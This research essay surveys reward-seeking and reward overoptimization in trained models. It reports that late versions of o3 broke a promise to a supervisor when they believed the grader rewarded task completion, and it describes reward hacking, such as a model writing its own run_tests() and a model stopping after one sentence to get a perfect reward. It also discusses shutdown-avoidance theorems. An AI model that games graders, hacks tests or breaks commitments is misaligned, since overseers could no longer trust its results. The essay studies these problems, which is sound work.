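A further evaluation made the choice less trivial. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

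| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 later. The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so most of its change came from learning that the grader wanted honesty.

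The result comes close to meeting Turner's original test. When the documents said that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, the late version left the task undone 91% of the time. But keeping a promise is also the decent thing to do, and the early version left the task undone 76% of the time under the same documents, so the case isn't clean. In a cleaner example, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewards even ones, and the model returned 4. The team picked that transcript by hand, so it shows only that such behavior occurs.

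Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. Their measure counts any model whose behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards, including one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal, so it can't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. The o3 versions in these evaluations also weren't rewriting their reward functions. The results are therefore consistent with Turner's narrow prediction, but anyone who read the 2022 essay and expected trained systems to be largely indifferent to their graders would have been wrong about late o3.

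The team also cites Anthropic's work on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which forms an internal representation of the grader. When researchers suppressed that representation during training, the model's behavior changed and its reward fell. Thinking about the grader apparently helps that model score well, and under the Price equation, a trait that does this spreads.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the o3 study's method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the o3 result. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter. Still, it is a reason to doubt the claim by Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, that models now generally converge on reward-seeking.

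### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

The amount of variety in training could explain why some models become reward-seekers and others don't. A robot trained only on trash can do well with habits specific to trash. Those habits are not enough for a system that must also solve mazes and write sonnets, and about the only thing its tasks have in common is that something scores the result. Turner noticed this in 2022 and answered that varied training selects just as strongly for systems that simply do each task.

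A rough count suggests that his answer is incomplete. Suppose a model makes T attempts, spread evenly over N kinds of task. For each kind of task, it starts with a specific habit that it uses in 1% of attempts at that task. It also starts with a general habit of working out what the grader wants, which it uses in 0.01% of all attempts. Training can strengthen each specific habit about 0.01 × T/N times and the general habit about 0.0001 × T times. If there are more than 100 kinds of task, training can strengthen the general habit more often than any specific one, even though the general habit starts out a hundred times rarer. If the general habit started out a thousand times rarer, this would take more than 1,000 kinds of task.

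*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. In its model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end, however unlikely it is at the start. The variety needed, plotted against the initial probability of reward-seeking on logarithmic scales, is close to a straight line. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it across different training setups and models, and they want to use measurements to settle questions that people now mostly argue about in words, such as how variety affects reward-seeking.

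The toy model uses Turner's method of tracking what training strengthens, without assuming that a system aims at the maximum. Under some conditions, training in the model still produces reward-seekers, which casts doubt on Turner's conclusion. If the model is right, whether a system seeks reward depends on measurable facts about its training, so neither "reward is the goal by definition" nor "reward is not the goal" is a safe assumption about the next system.

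### From useful to pursued

People make a similar leap when they reason about power. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as money, influence and their own survival. Many writers use it to predict that advanced AI systems will try to disempower humanity, almost regardless of their goals. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the standard defenses of the idea don't establish enough to support this prediction.

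Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together: that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The prediction of disaster requires the third. He grants that money would serve many of his own goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals won't necessarily sacrifice its other goals to get something useful. Turner objected to the same kind of inference when he denied that a network must pursue whatever would raise its reward.

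The most common informal argument that AI systems will seek power is that developers will build systems with goals people don't want, and that such systems will seek power as a result. Thorstad replies that almost any system is misaligned to some degree. Nobody would expect a system to overthrow governments because it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The argument works only if systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Known cases of training gone wrong are much milder, like the agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests it was supposed to open.

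Thorstad's evidence that better models will avoid extreme mistakes is less convincing. Stuart Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave good moral reasons. But the late version of o3 broke its promises even when it noted the conflict in its reasoning, so a model's stated principles are a poor guide to what it will do for a score. Thorstad also claims only that the arguments fail to establish the thesis, which could still be true of systems that nobody has built yet.

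Some researchers have tried to replace the informal arguments with theorems. In the best-known result, Turner and several colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, optimal policies for most reward functions keep their options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. For example, if an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, the optimal policy avoids shutdown in three cases out of four.

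Thorstad answers by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a set of 97 connected states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never leave. By the same reasoning, the agent will now choose Dreamland in 97 cases out of 100, so engineers could make almost any agent harmless by adding Dreamland. A defender can say that a sensible agent would treat all 97 states as one. Thorstad finds that reply reasonable, but it means that we could never infer the agent's preferences from the number of states. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and according to an essay Turner published a year later, training is not guaranteed to produce one.

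## The case for small experiments over imagination

Yudkowsky and Turner disagree about what training produces, but both forecast it mostly by reasoning. Researchers who take the third view would rather run an optimizer on a small scale, measure what it does, and extrapolate to the system they care about. They expect this to work because optimization is fairly regular, and similar curves keep appearing in small and large systems.

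It is hard to know which findings from small experiments will carry over. Biologists learned a great deal about human genes from viruses that infect bacteria, but someone who had seen only bacteria might also have concluded that humans reproduce by splitting in two. So it helps to start from a regularity that has already held outside the range where people first noticed it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) began the search for such regularities in reward models. Researchers had often seen overoptimization reduce true quality before then, but nobody had measured the effect carefully.

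### A stand-in for human raters

Measuring overoptimization requires checking true quality at many points as optimization increases. With human raters, each check would need many paid comparisons. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this expense by replacing the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treating its scores as true quality by definition. They called it the gold reward model.

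The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. The team then optimized a language model against one proxy at a time and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

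The experiments used two optimizers, ordinary reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling involves no further training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user gets only the top one. Raising n makes the optimization stronger.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To put weak and strong optimization on one scale, the team needed a measure of how far a policy had moved from where it started. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

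KL = average of log(new probability of an answer ÷ old probability of that answer)

The average is over the new policy's answers, and the logarithm is natural. KL is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the original model rarely gave.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use the simplest possible example, a model with one good answer and one bad answer that are equally likely. Best-of-2 returns the bad answer only if both samples are bad, so the good answer's probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4:

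KL = 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.13

KL can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n gets, because the policy can at most give the good answer every time.

For longer texts there is a standard formula. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. A single random answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the best of n has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The log of the ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the best of n, so

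KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 samples and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Taking sixty times as many samples increases it by only about 4, because KL grows with the logarithm of n.

The formula assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general the formula gives only an upper limit on KL. In the two-answer example with n = 10, it gives 1.40 when the true value is 0.69. Short answers repeat in tens of thousands of samples, so the largest KL values that Gao and colleagues report for best-of-n are probably somewhat too high. This hardly affects their forecasts, because they always calculated KL from n, and n is the number an engineer chooses.

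### Finding the peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of KL. Setting the original model's average gold score to zero, they found that these formulas fit:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the average gold score. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and have separate values in each formula. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

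Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

peak at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which gives

peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = β × d

Best-of-n falls back to the original model's quality at twice the d where it peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the d of its own peak.

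The published coefficients appear only in graphs, so take round numbers for illustration. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, where KL is 4 and n is about 147:

| Samples (n) | KL | d | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

People can predict the shape of this curve by intuition. Goodhart's law, an old saying in economics, is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Anybody who knows it would expect quality to rise while the proxy is still a fair guide, and then to fall. But nobody can find the peak just by thinking about what reward models are like, because a small change in β moves it a long way. If β were 0.2 instead of 0.25, the best n would be about 1,400 instead of 147. In the reinforcement learning formula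 with α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to a KL of 20. Watching the proxy's score during training doesn't reveal the peak either, because the score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall.

An intuitive guess can still do fairly well because the curve is quite flat near the top. Someone who guessed n = 1,000 in this example would lose only 5% of the possible gain, while someone who assumed that more is always better and used 60,000 would lose a third.

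The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is that Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results well up to n = 60,000. In terms of d, this was a modest extrapolation, from about 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support because they settled on it after experimenting with the full curves.

They also found that the coefficients change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Engineers can therefore measure the curves for a few small proxies and estimate the peak for a larger one. The third view depends on this kind of extrapolation.

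Some results went against the team's expectations. They thought a larger language model might exploit the proxy sooner, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for the only two sizes they tried, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given KL, and worked much like stopping training early. The team warns that this finding could depend heavily on the training settings.

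It's also not obvious why quality should fall instead of leveling off. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. When an optimizer selects answers with high proxy scores, part of the apparent gain is real:

real share of the gain = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real, so more optimization still helps. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must have some other pattern. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length anyone wants.

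### Later tests of the curve

The gold model is the weakest part of this experiment, since it is also a reward model that makes mistakes. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with one small proxy returned "A sponge". Best-of-30,000 returned a remark about potholes, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. If people would rate such answers lower than the gold model does, quality as people judge it could peak earlier than the curve suggests. The team lists this gap between labels and what people really want as the main limitation of the work.

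They also warn that their curves might break down once a policy is capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which none of the models they tested was. The late versions of o3 are closer, since they changed their behavior according to what they believed about the grader.

Later researchers tested whether the curve also appears with direct alignment algorithms, which skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three of these algorithms to train models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased, although one might expect overoptimization to go away without a separate reward model to exploit. Many of the runs that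 were free to move far from the starting model did best after only a quarter of their first pass through the data. The fall isn't inevitable, since the largest model showed little or no overoptimization under one of the algorithms.

The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fit these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in d did about as well, and the best-of-n formula is a quadratic in d. So the data support a hump-shaped curve but are not enough to determine its exact formula. The formula matters for extrapolation, because curves that agree near the peak can diverge far beyond it.

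KL can also mislead researchers when they move between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines a form of reinforcement learning that does not penalize a model for diverging from its starting point. A 2.8-billion-parameter model was badly overoptimized at KL values that 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediate collapse. Tests on only the smallest and largest models would not have revealed this problem.

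Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimization as choosing the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log n), where σ is the spread of true quality. A KL budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, and M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers. The tighter limit decides, so leaving out some constants,

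largest possible gain ≈ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log M)

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the largest gain by about 40%, which is less than most people would guess for 500 times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak quality depends on the amount of data, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. With error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest proxy, plain log M did almost exactly as well, so the case for the square root comes more from the theory than from that measurement. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

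### Accurate reward models can still fail

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how well it agrees with held-out judgments. This is also a small experiment, and it takes much less compute than a training run, but it tests the reward model before any optimization.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, presented at ICML 2025, proves that a good result on such a check doesn't guarantee a good policy. The proof compares error with regret. Error is the average gap between the learned reward and the true reward on the training data, as a fraction of the full range of rewards. Regret is how far the final policy falls short of the best possible one, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

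Suppose a style of harmful answer makes up 0.1% of the training data. A reward model that gave this style the highest score instead of the lowest, but was right about everything else, would have an average error of only 0.001. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward could use this style all the time, and its regret would then be 1. Lukas Fluri, who worked on the proof, gives the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, which hardly any training set would contain.

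Adding examples of that style fixes only that style. If there are 1,000 harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one must make up 0.1% of the data or less, whatever data the developers collect. With enough styles, no training set can guarantee low regret at a fixed level of error. Penalties for moving away from the starting model don't remove the problem in general.

The paper also proves that a low enough error does guarantee low regret if the training data give every possible action some probability. But the required error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest action. If some answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the data, the guarantee needs an average error below about one billionth.

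This worst-case result proves that a bad reward model with low error exists, but doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one. Lukas Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than its worst case. The result supports Yudkowsky's worry that an optimizer can find what the designer never considered. It also gives experimenters a reason to measure quality after optimization, not just the reward model's accuracy.

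In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories and then used the judges to train story writers. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test, at every size, than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the writer with the higher peak quality, even though it seems natural to expect more accurate judges to train better writers. Within a single training run, a judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

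The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family, and it may have favored writers trained by similar judges. When a different model compared the writers in two of the settings, those trained by verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. The reversal may therefore not hold for human readers, but accuracy on a fixed test didn't predict the outcome even by the gold model's standard.

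Process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of the final answer, provide an even clearer example of failure. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) put several through increasingly demanding tests. Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics barely affected the scores, which looks encouraging. The team then searched directly for text that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. This worked very well against one small grader but failed against a larger one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

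They then used the graders to train a small language model on competition mathematics. With the small grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen grader, which had resisted the direct attack, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to stop after a single opening sentence, which had no mistakes because it contained no mathematics.

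The low accuracy is probably partly because the problems were too hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but that can't explain why an empty solution got a perfect reward. Anyone who expected the familiar rise and then fall in true quality would also have been wrong, because true quality hardly rose at all. A short training run exposed the problem after tests that needed less compute had missed it, which is a good argument for experiments that include the optimizer.

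### Forecasting when hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast reward hacking before training begins. They trained language models to solve programming problems in settings with a known loophole. In the main setting, the prompt states that run_tests() will evaluate the model's code but doesn't include the function, so the model can write its own version that passes any code. Code that runs earns 0.5 points, and it earns 3 more if it passes either the real tests or the model's own. A second setting rewards code that works only on the examples in the prompt.

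The team recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes, each consisting of a starting model, an order of problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of all attempts are hacks. The onset varies between runs of the same recipe because the model's attempts are partly random.

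Their simulator, SimHack, doesn't contain a language model. It keeps three probabilities for every problem: that an attempt will be correct, a hack, or something else. A forecast works like this:

1. The team samples the starting model about 1,000 times on each problem to estimate the three probabilities.
2. The simulator picks the problems that the recipe schedules next and draws imaginary attempts from their probabilities.
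3. It compares each attempt's reward with the others on the same problem, as the real training algorithm does.
4. It updates the probabilities for all problems, including those it didn't pick, because a successful hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others.
5. It repeats this until the end of the planned run, then starts over, for 100 simulated runs in total.

The team estimated the strength of the effects in the fourth step from real training runs. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all under one recipe. They then forecast the results of eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, without using any of the larger model's training runs.

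Forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean the simulator ranked the recipes in exactly the right order.

For comparison, the team also took ten real runs of each recipe and used five to predict the median onset of the other five, repeating this with 100 random splits. These predictions were off by 23.5% on average, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator predicted better because it can average over 100 runs, while five real runs give a noisy estimate of the median when the onset varies so much.

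The advantage is smaller in forecasting the step by which the earliest fifth of runs would reach the onset, which matters to a developer who wants to stop safely before hacking takes over. On this measure, the simulator's average loss was 7.9%, against 8.3% for the real runs. Both methods also predicted the median onset for one of the eight recipes with zero error, which lowers their average errors. Without that recipe, the average errors for median onset are 12.9% and 26.9%.

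The simulator also needs little compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model takes about 49. Testing eight recipes with five real runs each would take nearly 2,000 GPU-hours.

In these experiments, Deng and colleagues also found that a model that hacks more before training does not always reach the onset sooner, contrary to a common intuition. A model with a higher initial rate of hacking sometimes took much longer to reach it, and a model that rarely hacked at first could discover the loophole and then exploit it more and more. The initial rate doesn't measure how strongly training will reinforce each hack, which depends on the rest of the recipe.

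Many researchers had also suspected that hacking would start earlier if the model made more attempts per problem, and it did. Training can reinforce a hack only after the model has tried it. If 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are hacks, 16 attempts have about a 15% chance of including at least one, and 64 attempts have about a 47% chance.

Many developers train on easy problems first and hard ones later. In these experiments, that order led to earlier hacking than many alternatives did. The team suggests that hacks face less competition when the hard problems are all at the end. The reward rule makes this plausible. A hack and a correct solution earn the same points, and the training algorithm reinforces each attempt according to how many standard deviations it scores above the average for its problem. If one attempt in 16 is a hack and the other 15 fail, the hack is about 3.9 standard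 deviations above the average. If eight of the others are correct, it is only about 0.9 above.

To find safer recipes, the team designed several problem orders by hand and used the simulator to pick four that looked promising. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these four orders than with four ordinary ones. The team used intuition to propose candidates, which is a more modest task than predicting the outcome of training unaided.

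The forecasts are still narrow. The test recipes used the same pool of problems and the same loophole as the runs used to train the simulator, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters. More importantly, the simulator predicts when a known loophole will become dominant, but not which new ones a model will find. The team had to know the loophole in advance to build a detector and count the hacks. A new kind of hack would count as "something else", or as "correct" if it also passed the real tests, and the forecast would give no warning.

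## Can experts tell what a reward function favours?

A few research groups have tested whether people who know reinforcement learning can tell what a reward function favors in a small task. These tests give an error rate, unlike failures picked out by critics. Most of the results come from Hungry-Thirsty, a grid world from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto.

The agent lives on a small grid with some walls, with food in one corner and water in another. On each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to be fed for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible. The best plan is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirsty again, and repeat.

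A reward function for this task is just four numbers, always in the same order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

### Thirty attempts at a reward function

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people from four US research universities to write a reward function. Seventeen were PhD students, one was a postdoc, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. One in-depth class on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents in the process. Because participants could test their choices, the task should have been easier than predicting an agent's behaviour from the reward function alone.

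To grade a reward function, Booth and colleagues calculated the policy that maximizes it and checked whether that policy keeps the agent fed for as long as the best possible policy does. If it did, they counted the function as valid for that layout. The grade depends only on the maximizing policy, so luck in training doesn't affect it.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water close together | Valid with food and water as far apart as possible |
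|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The team switched to the smaller grid after watching the first 12 participants struggle. The 47% comes from only 30 people, so the true rate for people like these could plausibly be from about 30% to 64%.

Participants could easily have succeeded with the function [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is fed, exactly the goal they had been told. This function is valid in every layout, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants shaped their functions by adding rewards or penalties for intermediate states, such as a bonus for not being thirsty. In this task, shaping mostly gave people a chance to make mistakes, though it helps in harder tasks, where an agent may rarely reach the final reward by chance and so has little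 to learn from.

Some of them may also, by chance, never have seen food and water at opposite corners. Food and water moved to new random corners whenever a participant trained a new agent, and four of the 12 possible placements put them at opposite corners. If all 12 were equally likely, someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. That person would have been in the same position as Alice, who hadn't expected her robot to meet lava.

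### Why one agent would drink forever

One participant, P25, submitted the function [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. P25 ranked being fed and not thirsty as the best state, worth 1, and being hungry and thirsty as the worst, worth −1. P25 also considered not being thirsty more important than being fed, so being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and being fed but thirsty got −0.35. The policy that maximizes this function stays at the water and drinks indefinitely, even though the reasoning behind it sounds sensible.

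A rough calculation shows why. It is an illustration, not part of the published study, and it ignores discounting and the 200-step limit. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry, and it is thirsty on about one step in ten, so it earns on average

0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step

Suppose the agent makes trips to the food instead. Once it arrives, it eats ten times on average before it has to leave. After each of the first nine times it is fed and not thirsty, and after the tenth it is fed but thirsty. In the 4 × 4 grid, the food can be three to nine steps from the water.

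| Part of the trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | +0.90 | +2.70 |
| Nine steps fed and not thirsty | +9.00 | +9.00 |
| One step fed but thirsty | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | −3.00 | −9.00 |
| One drink, at the average for a step at the water | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Total reward | 6.72 | 2.52 |
| Total steps | 17 | 29 |
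| Reward per step | 0.40 | 0.09 |

At nine steps, even a successful trip earns less per step than standing at the water. Many trips also fail because the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back, still hungry. It reaches the food in time on 73% of trips (0.9³) when the food is three steps away, but on only 39% (0.9⁹) when it is nine steps away. Including failed trips, foraging averages about 0.31 per step at a distance of three and −0.09 at a distance of nine. Foraging still beats the 0.17 per step from standing at the water when the food is four steps away, but not when it is five or more. Discounting would move this crossover somewhat.

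The same method agrees with a published result for another participant, P23, who submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Under this function, staying at the water earns 0.445 per step, while foraging earns about 0.62 when food and water are three steps apart and 0.38 when they are nine apart. Booth and colleagues found that P23's function was valid when food and water were at adjacent corners and invalid when they were as far apart as possible.

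The obvious repair to P25's function, replacing the 0.3 with 0 so that the agent gains nothing by standing around hungry, still fails at nine steps. Staying at the water then averages −0.10 per step and foraging about −0.20, because the agent loses 1 on every step of a long thirsty walk. The penalty for being hungry and thirsty mostly punishes the agent for leaving the water, though it looks like encouragement to find food. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], staying at the water earns nothing, so any trip that might reach the food is worth making.

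### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and Booth and colleagues sorted their remarks into themes. Most participants (83%) set their numbers by weighing how good each state was, as P25 did. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit each state. Booth and colleagues conclude that neglecting accumulation was the main cause of the invalid functions. Knox and Stone, two of the co-authors, reported in 2015 that people without expertise are similarly short-sighted when they train an agent with feedback.

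This diagnosis is plausible, although people don't say everything they think. Ranking states doesn't always lead to failure. If 25 of the 30 participants ranked states, they must have written at least nine of the 14 functions that were valid even in the hardest layouts. People can turn a ranking into good numbers, but the ranking doesn't determine how far apart the numbers should be, and the calculation for P25 depends on those gaps.

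People who consider how rewards accumulate can still misjudge how much they add up to. One participant, P23, warned that an agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", yet submitted a function that gives 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. P5 noticed afterwards that the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too large, because the agent would incur it on the way back to the water.

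A designer can get a reward function's maximum right and still not know how well an agent will learn from it. Booth and colleagues took 107 functions that participants had written, all of them valid in easy layouts, and trained agents on each with four algorithms in a world of 16 or 36 squares. They ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Between pairs of algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With the function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], one algorithm kept the agent fed for about 46 steps per episode and another for almost none. These results support Turner's view that the maximum is a poor guide to what training produces.

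Trial and error didn't reliably lead people to the better functions. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts, 15 had rejected a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, under one of these algorithms, the function P20 rejected kept agents fed for about 28 steps per episode, while the one P20 submitted kept them fed for about 0.2. The submitted function may have done better with P20's own algorithm and settings, which is how people end up fitting a reward function to one learner.

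### Choosing between two functions

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested whether practitioners could recognize a good reward function, which is a different skill from writing one. They showed 11 practitioners two Hungry-Thirsty reward functions at a time and asked which better matched a domain expert's preferences. The right answer was the function that produced better agents in training, averaged over three algorithms and many settings.

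Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half did no better than chance. One complained that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

The pairs weren't especially subtle. In 11 of the 12, only the worse function gives a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so someone who knew to avoid that reward would have got at least 11 right without any calculation. Agents trained on those 11 worse functions stayed fed for one or two steps out of 200, while agents trained on the better ones averaged 30 to 52. In the twelfth pair, the averages were 39 and 31 with a very wide spread, so a wrong answer there is understandable.

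Three of the 11 participants made no errors unaided. Each person made four choices in each condition, so a guesser would get all four right one time in 16, and three or more of 11 guessers would do so only about 3% of the time. Some people can probably read these functions well, which the 65% average doesn't show.

In the other two conditions, participants also saw a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did, step by step. An expert ranks several trajectories from best to worst, and a computer adds up the reward that each would earn under the proposed function. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree, using a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

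coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward function order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the expert.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. A safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A reckless driver who completes 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the function ranks reckless driving above staying parked. Most people would prefer staying parked. The four options (a safe trip, reckless driving, staying parked and a crash) form six pairs. The function ranks five pairs as people would and one the opposite way, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

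Participants chose correctly 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. These figures slightly overstate the tool's usefulness. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no mistakes, and participants didn't have to produce it. A real designer has to find someone who can rank the trajectories, which takes time.

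### Wishful thinking or bad arithmetic

These errors could come from the wishful search that Yudkowsky describes, in which people consider mainly options they like, or from a failure to add up rewards over time. We can't tell which from the share of valid functions, because everyone who writes a reward function intends it to produce good behavior, so any mistake will look like optimism.

Bad arithmetic explains P25's mistake better. An agent standing at the water is not an exotic possibility like a galaxy of molecular smiley faces. P25 had thought about being hungry but not thirsty, judged it fairly good, and given it a positive number. P25 did overlook the policy of staying in that state, but that policy is neither hard to imagine nor unpleasant to think about. To see the problem, P25 needed to compare 0.17 with the average for a trip.

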